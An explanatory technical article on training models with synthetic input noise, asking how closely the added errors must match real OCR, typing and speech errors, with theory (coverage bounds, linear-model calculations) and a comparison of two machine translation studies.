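# Whether Training for Noisy Input Needs the Real Error Distribution

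## What are training noise and the real error distribution?

Noise training prepares a machine learning model for faulty input by adding errors to its training examples and training it to give the right answer anyway. The method is common in work on text, images and speech. Researchers still disagree about how closely the added errors must resemble the errors in real input, and whether plain random noise works just as well.

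A team at an archive might want to find the names of people, places and organisations in scanned newspapers. It has several thousand clean sentences in which annotators have marked every name. But the newspaper text will come from optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns the image of a page into text and misreads some of it. Other sources produce different errors, such as typos in typed input and transcription mistakes in speech. *Beyond Clean Text* (2026) measured the effect of noise on event detection in Bangla. The large version of BanglaBERT, a language model for Bangla, reached an F1 score (a measure out of 100 that combines precision and recall) of 68.9 on clean test sentences and lost 14.6 points on average under noise.

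The ideal training material would be scanned text with the names marked, but very little exists, so the team will have to add errors to its clean sentences and keep the marks. It can either insert random typos, which takes a few lines of code, or collect pages that have both OCR output and a corrected transcription, measure how often each error occurs, and reproduce those errors at the same rates. Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2020) point out in *NAT* that such paired text is laborious to obtain. Different OCR engines also make different errors.

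### The noising process

A noising process is a conditional probability distribution, P(x̃ | x), that gives the probability of each possible corrupted version x̃ of a clean input x. Suppose an OCR engine reads the word "modern" correctly 97% of the time, as "modem" 2% of the time and as "rnodern" 1% of the time. Those probabilities are the engine's noising process for that word.

Real errors are the ones that people, recognition engines or sensors make in use. We can observe only samples from their distribution. Measured noise is training noise whose probabilities are estimated from such samples, which are pairs of clean and corrupted inputs. Random noise follows a simple hand-written rule, such as making character insertions, deletions and substitutions equally likely. A noise mismatch is any difference between the process that produces errors in training and the one that produces them at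 test time. Measured noise also has some mismatch, because it comes from a model fitted to a finite sample.

### Two ways to train on corrupted copies

Write y for the correct labels of a sentence and L for the ordinary training loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from those labels. Data augmentation applies this loss to the clean sentence and to its corrupted copy:

augmentation loss = L(x, y) + α · L(x̃, y)

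The weight α sets how much the corrupted copy counts. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary training, and setting α = 1, as Namysl and colleagues do in their main experiments, counts both copies equally.

Stability training leaves the labels out of the second term and compares the model's two outputs with each other:

stability loss = L(x, y) + α · D(f(x), f(x̃))

Here f(x) is the model's output, which for a name finder is a probability for each class of name, and D measures the distance between two outputs. For classification, *NAT* uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence as D. This is the sum over all classes of p · log(p/q), where p is the model's probability for a class on the clean copy and q is its probability for the same class on the corrupted copy. The divergence is zero when the two outputs are identical.

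An invented example shows how the augmentation loss and the stability term differ. A model gives "York" a probability of 0.9 of being a place and 0.1 of being an organisation. For the misread "Vork", it gives 0.6 and 0.4. With natural logarithms, the second term of the augmentation loss is −log 0.6, or 0.51, and the stability term is 0.23. If the model instead wrongly gives "place" only 0.2 for both copies, the augmentation term rises to 1.61. The stability term falls to zero because the outputs agree, so only the loss on the clean copy can still correct the mistake.

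Stability training comes from image recognition. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, first tried augmentation with Gaussian noise (small independent random changes to every pixel) and found that it made the model worse at its original task, where a ranking score of 7,312 without noise fell to 5,065 at the strongest noise they list. Comparing outputs avoided this. They wanted to protect the model against JPEG compression, resizing and cropping, but deliberately trained with Gaussian noise, which doesn't look much like any of these, because they argued that robustness to one explicitly chosen class of distortions does not carry over to other classes. Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, later found that the method matched or beat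 augmentation for specific image distortions. On text, augmentation seemed slightly better in *NAT*, so neither loss is better everywhere.

The noising process enters both formulas only through the draw of x̃. A developer can therefore replace random noise with measured noise without changing anything else, which makes a clean comparison possible. If the training software draws a fresh x̃ at every pass, the second term comes to approximate an average over P(x̃ | x).

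### How one word becomes a corrupted word

For text, *NAT* stores the noising process in a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each character and one column for each possible replacement. An extra symbol, ε, stands for no character, so replacing a character with ε deletes it and replacing ε with a character inserts one.

To fill the table with measured noise, one aligns each corrupted sentence with its corrected version by the smallest number of single-character edits (the Levenshtein distance) and counts. To fill it with random noise, one picks a noise level η and splits it evenly between the three kinds of edit. With an alphabet of 80 characters, an assumption for the sake of the example, and η at 10 percent, the random table looks like this:

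| Clean symbol | Outcome | Formula | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty slot | stays empty | 1 − η/3 | 0.967 |
| Empty slot | becomes one particular character | (η/3) / 80 | 0.0004 |
| Character | stays as it is | 1 − 2η/3 | 0.933 |
| Character | disappears | η/3 | 0.033 |
| Character | becomes one particular other character | (η/3) / 79 | 0.0004 |

For the word "York", the procedure first puts an empty slot before the word and after every letter, which gives ε Y ε o ε r ε k ε. It then draws a replacement for each of the nine symbols from that symbol's row. If the draw for "Y" is "V" and the other symbols stay the same, the result is ε V ε o ε r ε k ε, which becomes "Vork" when the empty slots are removed. If only the "r" changed, to ε, the result would be "Yok", and if only the last slot changed, to "k", it would be "Yorkk".

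Under this table, "York" is unchanged in about 64 percent of draws, so a noise level that sounds modest damages more than a third of four-letter words. The error "Vork" turns up about three times in 10,000, as often as "Qork" or "7ork". A measured table would give these errors different probabilities. The one that Namysl and colleagues estimated from the output of Tesseract, a widely used OCR engine, gives more weight to confusions between characters of similar shape, such as "$" read as "5" or a comma read as a full stop. The sampling steps are the same for both tables.

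### Does the corrupted copy keep its label?

Augmentation trains the model to give the corrupted copy x̃ the label of x, which is only right if the noise has left the correct label unchanged. Stability training uses no label for x̃, but it makes the same assumption because it trains the model to give similar outputs for x and x̃. *NAT* limits the assumption to noise that should still let a human reader infer the label from the damaged word and its context, and equates this with a character error rate (edits divided by the number of characters in the clean text) of at most 20 percent.

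That limit is a rule of thumb about quantity, and a single edit can be enough to break the assumption. *Empirical Error Modeling Improves Robustness of Noisy Neural Sequence Labeling* (Namysl, Behnke and Köhler, 2021) gives an example in which "a nice search engine" becomes "a mice search engine". "Mice" inherits the label "adjective", which is the intended answer and one a reader can recover, but a model that relies on the spelling could reasonably predict "noun".

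Newer recognition systems make it even harder to assume that noise leaves labels correct. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models (language models that also take images as input) on 175 typewritten pages from the archives of the Uruguayan dictatorship. The best model had a median character error rate of 1.72 percent, far below *NAT*'s limit, yet the errors of such models included altered names and fluent words that were not on the page. Whether noise preserves labels depends on the task as much as on the noise. A swapped surname leaves the label correct if the task is only to mark where a person's name appears, but makes it false if the task is to identify who the document is about.

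### What can "matching real errors" mean?

Researchers who say their training noise matches the real errors can mean quite different things. The loosest claim is that the noise contains the right kinds of error. Character edits cover ordinary misreadings, but they produce a fluent wrong word only by chance. Typing produces other kinds of error. *KeySense* (2026), a system for typing with all ten fingers resting on a touchscreen, mostly has to handle slips to a neighbouring key and extra taps from resting fingers. Two recognisers can also make different kinds of error on the same lines. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues, 2026) compared the dedicated recogniser TrOCR with Qwen, a general vision-language model, on eighteenth-century print. TrOCR was more faithful to the old spelling but more prone to errors that cascade along a line, while Qwen made fewer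 errors overall but sometimes silently normalised the spelling.

The real noise level of OCR depends on the engine and the pages. In the 2021 benchmarks of Namysl and colleagues, Tesseract 4 got 3.5 percent of the words and punctuation marks wrong when the page images had only pixel noise, and 16.4 percent wrong when images of the same sentences were also warped.

A finer match also reproduces which characters replace which. At the same noise level, a measured confusion matrix differs from a random one only in these replacements and in the balance between insertions, deletions and substitutions.

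A confusion matrix also ignores context, because it treats each character separately. A recogniser that reads "rn" as "m", for example, has merged two characters. The random table above can produce this merger by deleting one letter and changing the other, but does so only about three times in 100,000. A recogniser with a 1% rate of this mistake would produce it several hundred times as often as the table does. Training noise has coverage if it gives non-negligible probability to every corruption that real errors produce, and whether three in 100,000 qualifies is a matter of judgement. To capture context, Namysl and colleagues replaced the matrix in 2021 with a small translation model that turns clean text into erroneous text, generating each character based on the whole input and its previous output.

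The finest level is the arrangement of errors across a text. Real errors cluster. The same 2021 work plots how many sentences have how many damaged words, and in OCR output some passages are perfect while others are barely legible. Both confusion matrices, random and measured, give a bell-shaped curve instead, with most sentences damaged to a middling degree. This follows from drawing every character independently. (The OCR errors in that plot are genuine, but the pages are not: the team rendered clean sentences as images and distorted them.)

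The damage errors do depends on how they cluster as well as how many there are. Repushko and Chepel (2026), in *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?*, ran a handwriting recogniser on Greek papyri and built synthetic twins of each output, with the same text and the same number of errors but with the errors scattered singly. A classifier of document types, trained on clean text, scored an F1 of 0.86 on the clean versions, 0.82 on the real output and 0.50 on the twins. They attribute this to real errors coming in runs and leaving the text in between intact. In the real output, 60 percent of four-letter sequences survived, against 37 percent in the twins. The gap was much smaller for one of their four models, so its size depends on what a model takes as input. The experiment varies the test noise and not the training noise, but it still makes claims such as "we trained at the real noise level" hard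 to interpret, because errors in 20 percent of characters can do very different amounts of damage.

### Recovered share and the two claims

Raw scores from different studies are hard to compare, since noise costs one model 3 points and another 25. Recovered share puts them on one scale. It is the part of the loss that noise training wins back:

recovered share = (noisy accuracy with noise training − noisy accuracy without it) / (clean accuracy − noisy accuracy without it)

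Suppose a model trained on clean text scores 90 on clean input and 70 on noisy input, a drop of 20 points. If training on random noise raises the noisy-input score to 82, the model recovers 12 of those 20 points, so its recovered share is 60 percent. If training on measured noise raises the score to 84, the recovered share is 70 percent. This measure ignores any drop in accuracy on clean input. When noise lowers the score by only a point or two, small chance differences in training can also change the recovered share a lot.

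People often confuse the claim that random noise improves accuracy on noisy input over training on clean text alone with the claim that it improves accuracy as much as measured noise does. In this invented example, the first claim is true (82 against 70) and the second is false (82 against 84). The increase from 70 to 82 is evidence only for the first claim.

Not every success of noise training supports even the first claim. *Beyond Clean Text* reports better robustness after training on a mixture of clean text and speech transcripts, but those transcripts contain a recogniser's own errors, so the result is not evidence that random noise helps. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) does use random noise. After further training on noisy text, the outputs of a panel of large language models changed less under character noise, with the average shift falling from 0.30 to 0.17, where zero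 means no change. However, the test noise was also synthetic, and such a gain may not carry over to real errors. An early version of the papyrus study retrained the classifiers on synthetic errors. This helped on synthetic errors, but no retrained model beat its clean-trained counterpart on real output.

Testing the second claim requires comparing noise models directly on the same real errors. Namysl and colleagues did this in 2020 and found at most a slight advantage for the measured matrix. *Efficient Domain Adaptation for Text Line Recognition via Decoupled Language Models* (2026) compared two noise models for training a system that corrects recognised handwriting. The character error rate was 6.35 percent with random edits and 5.65 percent with a list of likely confusions, such as "rn" for "m". This is imperfect evidence against the second claim, because the list was based on knowledge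 of how cursive letters run together rather than on counted errors.

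## When can training on the wrong noise work in principle?

The advantage of realistic noise over random noise varied across the comparisons above, and theory partly explains why. Training on the wrong noise guarantees some level of performance on real errors if the training noise produces all of them often enough, but the guarantee is often too weak to be useful. For a linear model, one can calculate exactly how much each kind of mismatch hurts performance.

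### The coverage bound

Write P(x̃ | x) for the noising process behind the real errors and Q(x̃ | x) for the training noise. Suppose that no corruption is more than C times as likely under real errors as under training noise:

P(x̃ | x) ≤ C · Q(x̃ | x) for every x and x̃

Take a clean sentence x with labels y. Its expected loss on real errors is the loss on each possible corruption, weighted by how often that corruption occurs. The loss L is never negative, so putting C · Q in place of P cannot make any term smaller:

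Σ P(x̃ | x) · L(x̃, y) ≤ C · Σ Q(x̃ | x) · L(x̃, y)

The left side is the expected loss on real errors, and the right side is C times the expected loss on training noise. Averaging over all clean sentences preserves the inequality. If C is 3 and the model has a loss of 0.05 on training noise, its loss on real errors is at most 0.15. The 0.05 must be an average over fresh sentences and fresh noise, because a model can lower its loss on training examples by memorising them. Hagmann, Staniek and Riezler (2025), in *Compositionality in Time Series*, prove a version for training and test distributions in general, and credit the observation behind it to Ben-David and Urner. The result holds for any model, including a deep network.

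The guarantee is weak because C can be large. Under the random table in the previous section, "York" becomes "Vork" about three times in 10,000. If a recogniser makes that mistake 3 percent of the time, C is at least 100. A loss of 0.02 on training noise then guarantees, at best, a loss below 2 on real errors, which is well above the 0.69 loss of a model that gives two classes equal probability.

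The real loss may be far lower than the bound, which allows for the case where all of the model's loss falls on corruptions that are too rare in the training noise. A model that has learned to recognise a place name from the words around "Qork" and "7ork" will probably cope with "Vork" too, but the bound doesn't account for this.

If training noise never produces some real error, C is infinite and the guarantee disappears. For example, noise that only replaces letters can never turn "York" into "Yok". Coverage can also hold in only one direction. Shuffling all the letters of a word will sometimes swap just two neighbours, but a single swap of neighbours cannot produce most shuffles. This matters for experiments on letter order in machine translation.

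Even when C is finite, it can be very large for a whole sentence, because the ratios for individual characters multiply. If a sentence contains k independent errors, each c times as likely in reality as in training, they contribute a factor of c to the power k. Five errors with a ratio of 4 contribute 4⁵ = 1,024. Intact characters also affect the ratio. If real errors affect 2 percent of characters and training noise affects 10 percent, a 100-character sentence is about 5,000 times as likely to have no errors in use as in training, because (0.98/0.90)¹⁰⁰ is about 5,000. The bound is therefore almost useless for whole sentences. It is more useful if the correct label depends only on a few characters around a word, since the ratio then needs to cover only those characters.

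Training with too much noise affects C differently from training with too little. If the real and training noise are both Gaussian on each of d features, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 respectively, C is 2 to the power d. If the standard deviations are swapped, C is infinite, because larger and larger disturbances become vanishingly rare in the training noise compared with the real noise. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026), which adds noise to a network's weights rather than its inputs, has a similar theorem that the loss at a smaller training noise level cannot bound the loss at a larger test level.

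The bound also provides a rough check. If a model's loss on real errors is three times its loss on fresh training noise, C must be at least 3. Hagmann and colleagues use such ratios to judge synthetic intensive-care records. A forecasting model's error was 1.375 times as high on randomly recombined records as on the originals, and 0.997 times as high on records recombined from segments that occur in similar contexts. But a ratio near 1 for a single model is weak evidence, because another model might do badly on the cases that the synthetic data lack.

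### Domain randomisation

Robotics researchers rely on coverage when they use domain randomisation. They train a controller or an image model in a simulator and vary the simulator's settings at random, so that the real world may look like one more variation. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained an object detector only on simulated images with unrealistic random textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 cm.

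Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, worked out when training in simulators should succeed in a real environment. They assume a set of M simulators, one of which behaves exactly like the real environment, and an ideal training procedure that finds the policy (the rule for choosing actions) with the highest average reward over all M. A policy's gap in an environment is how much less reward it earns there than the best possible policy for that environment.

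Suppose some policy has a gap of at most G in every simulator. The trained policy has the best average result, so its average gap is also at most G. Gaps are never negative, so its gap in any single simulator is at most M times the average, and its gap in the real environment is at most M · G. This is the coverage argument with M in place of C, since training draws the real environment with probability 1/M. With infinitely many simulators, the bound is G divided by the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real environment, plus a small term for the remaining difference.

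Three of their conditions are relevant to noise training. First, the set of simulators must include the real environment. Second, training must sample environments close to the real one with reasonable probability. They construct a large simulator class without this property, in which the gap grows in proportion to the length of the task. Third, the policy must remember what has happened so far so that it can adapt to the friction or wind it encounters. Something similar may hold for text, since a model that reads a whole page has far more evidence of an engine's typical errors than one that reads a single word.

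Chen and colleagues note, however, that engineers using domain randomisation usually calibrate the simulator against the physical system before they randomise it, so the method's success doesn't quite show that random noise works without measurement. In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved that the method improves with more data at the best possible rate on a standard control problem, but only with an appropriately chosen sampling distribution.

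### An exact calculation for a linear model

A linear model with squared loss shows how much is lost when the noise is wrong. Let the clean input x be a list of features with mean zero and covariance S, a matrix that holds the variance of each feature and how the features vary together. The correct output is w*ᵀx, where w* are the true weights. Training adds noise n with mean zero and covariance N, independent of x, and looks for weights w that minimise the average squared error:

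E[(w*ᵀx − wᵀ(x + n))²] = (w* − w)ᵀ S (w* − w) + wᵀ N w

The first term on the right is the error from using weights other than the true ones. The second is the error that the noise passes through to the output. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives (S + N) w = S w*, and therefore

w = (S + N)⁻¹ S w*

This solution depends on the noise only through its covariance. Standard Gaussian noise and noise that is +1 or −1 with equal probability lead to the same weights, because both have variance 1. In this setting, training noise can have the wrong shape and still work as well as the real noise, provided it has the same covariance.

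Training on noise with the wrong covariance increases the test error. In one example, two independent features have variance 1 each (so S is the identity matrix), the true weights are (1, 1), and the real noise has variance 1 and affects only the first feature. The test risk is the average squared error under that real noise.

| Training noise | Variance on features 1 and 2 | Learned weights | Test risk | Risk on clean input |
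|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 0 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Matched | 1 and 0 | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Even | 0.5 and 0.5 | (0.667, 0.667) | 0.667 | 0.222 |
| Wrong feature | 0 and 1 | (1, 0.5) | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Excessive | 4 and 4 | (0.2, 0.2) | 1.32 | 1.28 |

Training on matched noise halves the risk because the model learns to rely less on the unreliable feature. Noise spread evenly across both features achieves two thirds of that improvement, without requiring knowledge of which feature is noisy in practice. Adding noise only to the reliable feature is worse than adding none, because the model relies less on that feature without reducing its reliance on the unreliable one. Too much noise also does harm, because the model becomes so insensitive to its input that it no longer fits the clean data.

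In this example, even noise works best at a variance of 0.5. It helps at any variance below 2 and harms above that, so a developer could use nearly four times the best variance and still gain something.

The two-thirds figure depends on having only two features. With ten features, each with a true weight of 1, and real noise on just one of them, the best even noise lowers the risk from 1 to 0.91 and matched noise lowers it to 0.5, so even noise achieves only 18 percent of the possible improvement. If the real noise affects all ten features equally, even noise is the matched noise and achieves the full improvement. Generic noise is therefore a good substitute when real errors are spread widely, but a poor one when they are concentrated in a few places.

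*The Matching Principle* (Rajput, 2026) makes a stronger claim for even noise. It studies a penalty on a model's sensitivity to its input, which has the same effect as small added noise, and proves that for a linear model, an even penalty of any strength gives less drift than no penalty. Drift is how far the model's internal representation moves when noise hits the input. It doesn't measure how well the model fits the labels, so the result is consistent with the last row of the table. The excessive noise there cuts the term corresponding to drift from 1 to 0.04, but the risk still rises because the model has stopped fitting the labels.

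His other theorem is consistent with the table. If the penalty misses a direction in which real noise moves the input, some drift remains no matter how strong the penalty is. In the example, noise on the second feature never reduces the model's exposure to noise on the first. If the penalty reaches every relevant direction, a matched penalty and an even one differ only by a constant factor as the penalty grows.

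### Noise as a smoothness penalty

For models that aren't linear, a similar result holds as long as the noise is small. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, started from a network with output y(x) and target t, trained with squared error. For a small disturbance ξ of a single input, the output is approximately

y(x + ξ) ≈ y(x) + ξ · y′(x) + ½ ξ² · y″(x)

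Put this into the squared error and average over the noise. The terms in ξ vanish because the noise has mean zero, and the terms in ξ² leave the noise variance η². One of them contains the slope squared. Another multiplies the second derivative y″ by the error y − t, and Bishop showed that it is negligible at the minimum, where the errors average out to almost nothing. What remains is

error with noise ≈ error without noise + η² · average of y′(x)²

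With several inputs, the last term is the sum of the squared slopes for all of them. Training with small noise is therefore the same as training on clean data with a penalty on steep responses. This penalty is a form of regularisation, which means anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. In the linear model, the slopes are the weights, and the penalty becomes the term wᵀNw from the calculation above.

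Training with random noise can help with errors it doesn't resemble because it makes the model less sensitive to small changes of every kind. Some of the benefit may have nothing to do with errors, since Bishop started from the observation that noise can improve performance on new clean data.

The approximation fails once the noise is large, because the whole noise distribution then matters and not just its variance. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, point out that a network trained on noisy input effectively learns a blurred version of its target, with each value averaged over the noise distribution. Suppose the target is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. At an input of 0.5, Gaussian noise with variance 1 blurs the target to 0.69. Noise that is +1 or −1 with equal probability also has variance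 1 but blurs the target to 0.5.

### When a mismatch beats a match

Matched noise has always come out best so far, but it isn't guaranteed to. González and Abu-Mostafa (2015), in *Mismatched Training and Test Distributions Can Outperform Matched Ones*, showed that a model can do better on test data when its training data come from a different distribution. For example, suppose we fit a straight line through the origin to noisy measurements. The estimated slope has a quarter of the variance when the measurements are at −1 and 1 instead of −0.5 and 0.5, so −1 and 1 are better training inputs even if every test input lies at ±0.5.

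The simulations in González's *Optimal Data Distributions in Machine Learning* (2015) paired 31 distributions on the interval from −1 to 1 as training and test distributions. They averaged results over many randomly generated target functions so that no single function could favor a particular distribution. For classification with 100 training examples, the mismatched training set outperformed the matched one in most runs for 14 percent of the pairs. For regression, it did so for 30 percent of the pairs with 100 examples, 21 percent with 500 and 20 percent with 3,000.

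Even when training on mismatched data gives lower error in most runs, the improvement can be small. In one regression example with 500 training points, the expected error was 1.0429 times the label-noise variance when training on mismatched data and 1.0440 times when training on matched data. González obtained larger gains by calculating the best training distribution for each test distribution. With 100 examples, the gains ranged from 0.5 percent for a uniform test distribution to 46 percent for a steep exponential one.

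The advantage comes either from limited data with noisy labels or from a model too simple for its target, which can fit some inputs better only by fitting others worse. The error due to limited, noisy data shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. González also computes the best training distribution from the test distribution, so deliberately exploiting a mismatch requires knowing what the test data look like. The mismatch in these simulations concerns which inputs appear in training; the same rule labels all of them, and none are corrupted.

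In *Precise Performance of Linear Denoisers in the Proportional Regime*, Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi (2026) study a setting closer to noise training. They add noise to a limited number of clean examples and train a linear model to remove it. With unlimited data, the solution has the same form as above, (S + N)⁻¹S, and matched noise is best, but with limited data the best training noise generally differs from the test noise.

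The effect can be small under their formula. Suppose the signal has total variance 1, the real noise has total variance 0.5, and there are three training examples per feature. The best training noise then has variance 0.2 and gives an error of 0.479, compared with 0.5 when the training noise matches the real noise. With ten examples per feature, the best variance is about 0.45 and the two errors are within 0.2 percent of each other. When the real noise is stronger than the signal, the best training noise is stronger than the real noise.

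Recent theoretical results are mixed on whether training on mismatched data has a fundamental advantage. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) warns that earlier gains from mismatched data may only reflect learning methods that were not the best available. Yet it also proves that some classes of Boolean functions (functions with true-or-false inputs and outputs) can be learned under some training distribution but not when the training and test distributions are the same. For noise training, this suggests that matched noise isn't automatically optimal, but with plenty of data and a flexible model there is little reason to expect the wrong noise to beat it.

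### What fails to carry over to deep networks and text

Deep networks break the rule that only the covariance of the noise matters. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) alternated between clean and noisy training epochs and found that the best type of noise depended on the architecture. Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, tended to benefit more from impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. Networks built on attention benefited more from Gaussian noise. The linear calculation does not predict this difference. Rajput proves his theorems only for linear models and tests deep ones experimentally. In all seven of his application areas, at least one penalty on sensitivity worked better than no penalty, but it was not always the even penalty.

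Text fits the theory even less well because its errors are never small. A character is either right or wrong, so Bishop's approximation, which assumes small noise, does not apply. Language models turn text into numerical vectors, but one wrong letter can split a familiar word into several unfamiliar fragments and change those vectors greatly. Recognition errors also depend on the character, whereas the linear derivation requires noise independent of the input.

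The coverage bound applies to text without any change, but a model can satisfy it and still make a mistake that no amount of data will correct. Suppose that "nice" is 20 times as common as "mice" in some collection and that the recogniser reads "n" as "m" 5 percent of the time. Among 2,000 occurrences of "nice" and 100 of "mice", it turns about 100 occurrences of "nice" into "mice", so about half of the "mice" in the output were "nice" on the page. Under the random table, the same error happens to fewer than one "nice" in 2,000, and the chance that "mice" in the output was "nice" on the page is below 1 percent. C is about 120 for this error, so coverage formally holds. Yet a perfect model trained on the random noise would treat nearly every "mice" as genuine, and in use it would be wrong about half of them.

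Training on the wrong noise does little harm when the neighbouring words are enough to identify the intended word, as in "a mice search engine". When they leave both readings open, the model has to rely on how often each error occurs, and it learns the wrong frequencies from random noise.

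## Why did two machine translation studies reach opposite answers?

Two studies tested whether training on random noise helps machine translation models handle human misspellings, and they reached opposite answers. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) found that it barely helped. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues, 2019) found that it could recover half of the quality lost to misspellings. Both studies translated TED talks from German, French and Czech into English and took their test errors from largely the same collections of human misspellings.

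They measured quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences in a translation also occur in a human reference translation, with a penalty for output that is too short.

### One translator for each kind of error

Belinkov and Bisk's main model reads each word through a convolutional network, whose filters slide over the letters six at a time. They made several noisy copies of the training text, each with one kind of error, and trained a separate model on each copy. In one copy, they swapped two neighbouring letters inside every word of at least four letters. In another, they put the letters of every word in random order, and in a third, they replaced one letter per word with its neighbour on the keyboard.

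They collected human misspellings from Wikipedia edit histories and from essays by language learners. They then replaced every word in the text that had a recorded misspelling with that misspelling, or with one chosen with equal probability if there were several. This is a crude kind of measured noise because it uses real misspellings without their real frequencies.

The table gives their German scores. The last two rows come from models trained on a mixture of errors, with one kind drawn for each sentence.

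| Training text | Clean test | Swaps | Scrambling | Keyboard slips | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.79 | 9.25 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| Swaps | 32.66 | 34.76 | 2.19 | 4.78 | 13.37 |
| Scrambling | 33.65 | 33.44 | 33.56 | 3.00 | 14.47 |
| Keyboard slips | 32.87 | 10.13 | 1.16 | 33.28 | 13.88 |
| Human errors | 25.79 | 8.20 | 0.93 | 4.80 | 34.59 |
| Scrambling and keyboard slips | 32.03 | 31.57 | 31.58 | 31.23 | 15.59 |
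| Scrambling, keyboard slips and human errors | 31.29 | 30.93 | 30.04 | 29.81 | 31.60 |

Most models cope only with the kinds of errors they trained on. The exception is the model trained on scrambling, which also handles swaps, while the model trained on swaps fails on scrambling. Swaps are only some of the rearrangements that scrambling can produce.

However, coverage alone would not have predicted how well this works. A five-letter word such as "noise" has two possible swaps of neighbouring inner letters and 120 possible orderings of all its letters, so a given swap is 60 times as likely under swap noise as under scrambling. With a ratio that large, the coverage bound guarantees almost nothing, yet the model trained on scrambling scores 33.44 on swaps, close to the 34.76 of the model trained on them. Belinkov and Bisk examined the filters and found that scrambling had made the weights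 within each filter nearly equal. The model had come to treat a word more or less as an unordered set of letters, which a swap does not change.

Training on synthetic noise helped little with human errors. The clean-trained model scored 14.02 on them, and the best model trained only on synthetic noise scored 15.59. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German misspellings by hand and classed 34 percent as phonetic, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32 percent as omitted letters. Their synthetic rules do not directly produce either kind.

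The model trained on human errors scored 34.59 on such errors, but its score on clean text fell by 9 points. Much of that fall probably came from how the researchers built the training text. They replaced every occurrence of any word for which they had a misspelling, so the model almost never saw the correct spelling of 1,344 German words that make up 37 percent of the text. Mixing in scrambled sentences brought the clean score back to 32.37 and still gave 33.00 on human errors. Training on human errors therefore doesn't have to cause a large loss on clean text.

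### A random mixture that worked

Karpukhin and colleagues left 60 percent of the training words unchanged and made one random edit to each of the others. They deleted a character in 10 percent of all words, inserted one in 10 percent, replaced one in 10 percent, and swapped two adjacent characters in 10 percent. They used human misspellings only in the test. On test text with as many words misspelled as their collection allowed, this training raised the German score from 12.49 to 23.34. On clean text, the German score fell from 34.20 to 33.53, and the French and Czech scores changed less.

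They then trained German models on a single type of edit, and on the mixture with one type left out. These are the scores on human errors:

| Edit | Only this edit | All edits except this one |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.39 | 14.96 |
| Insertion | 15.00 | 18.81 |
| Substitution | 11.99 | 20.23 |
| Swap | 14.04 | 23.07 |

Deletion matters most, since leaving it out of the mixture lowers the score by 8.38 points. Substitution slightly lowers the score when used alone, but leaving it out of the mixture also lowers the score, by 3.11 points. The edits seem to work better together, because their separate gains add up to 8.46 points and the full mixture gains 10.85. Part of that difference may come from the amount of noise, though, as a single type changes only 10 percent of the words and the full mixture changes 40 percent.

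In their preprint, Karpukhin and colleagues conjecture that deletions and insertions matter because they move the remaining letters closer together or further apart, which forces the character filters to tolerate letters in unexpected places. They did not inspect the filters to check this.

### The recovered shares in three languages

These recovered shares take each study's own clean-trained model as the reference.

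| Source language | Belinkov and Bisk, best synthetic noise | Belinkov and Bisk, human errors | Karpukhin and colleagues, random mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 8% | 99% | 50% |
| French | 5% | 74% | 28% |
| Czech | 0% | 72% | 21% |

These figures come from different translation models, so the gap between columns does not measure the effect of the noise alone. The tests also differ in how many words human errors affect. Only the German row comes close to a fair comparison, with about 40 percent of test words affected in both studies. In French, the share is 41 percent for Belinkov and Bisk and 54 percent for Karpukhin and colleagues, and in Czech it is 51 and 25 percent.

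Karpukhin and colleagues also counted how many of the human errors a single edit could produce. The three edits other than substitution account for 49 percent of the errors in German, 26 percent in French and 13 percent in Czech, which ranks the languages in the same order as their recovered shares. Including substitutions raises the figures to 66, 36 and 55 percent, which puts Czech above French even though Czech recovered less.

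Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that random substitutions may imitate real ones badly. The Czech data make this plausible, because the misspellings come from learners, who often confuse particular pairs such as "z" and "s" or "g" and "k". Substitutions drawn from the whole alphabet rarely produce these pairs. If the suggestion is correct, measured noise would help most where people replace letters predictably. But three languages are too few to establish a pattern, and the researchers did not try a better substitution model.

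### Which difference in design matters?

The two experiments differ in at least four respects.

| | Belinkov and Bisk | Karpukhin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic errors | Swaps, scrambling, keyboard slips | Deletions, insertions, substitutions, swaps |
| Training words changed | Nearly all that are long enough | 40 percent |
| Noise during training | One fixed noisy copy | New errors at every pass |
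| Translator | Recurrent network with two layers | Transformer with six layers |

Karpukhin and colleagues attribute the opposite answers to the types of error used in training, the only explanation that either group tested. In their ablation, training on swaps alone gained 1.55 points, and training on substitutions alone lost half a point. These results resemble the poor ones that Belinkov and Bisk got with similar errors. The test is incomplete because Karpukhin and colleagues did not train on swaps and substitutions together without the other two edits.

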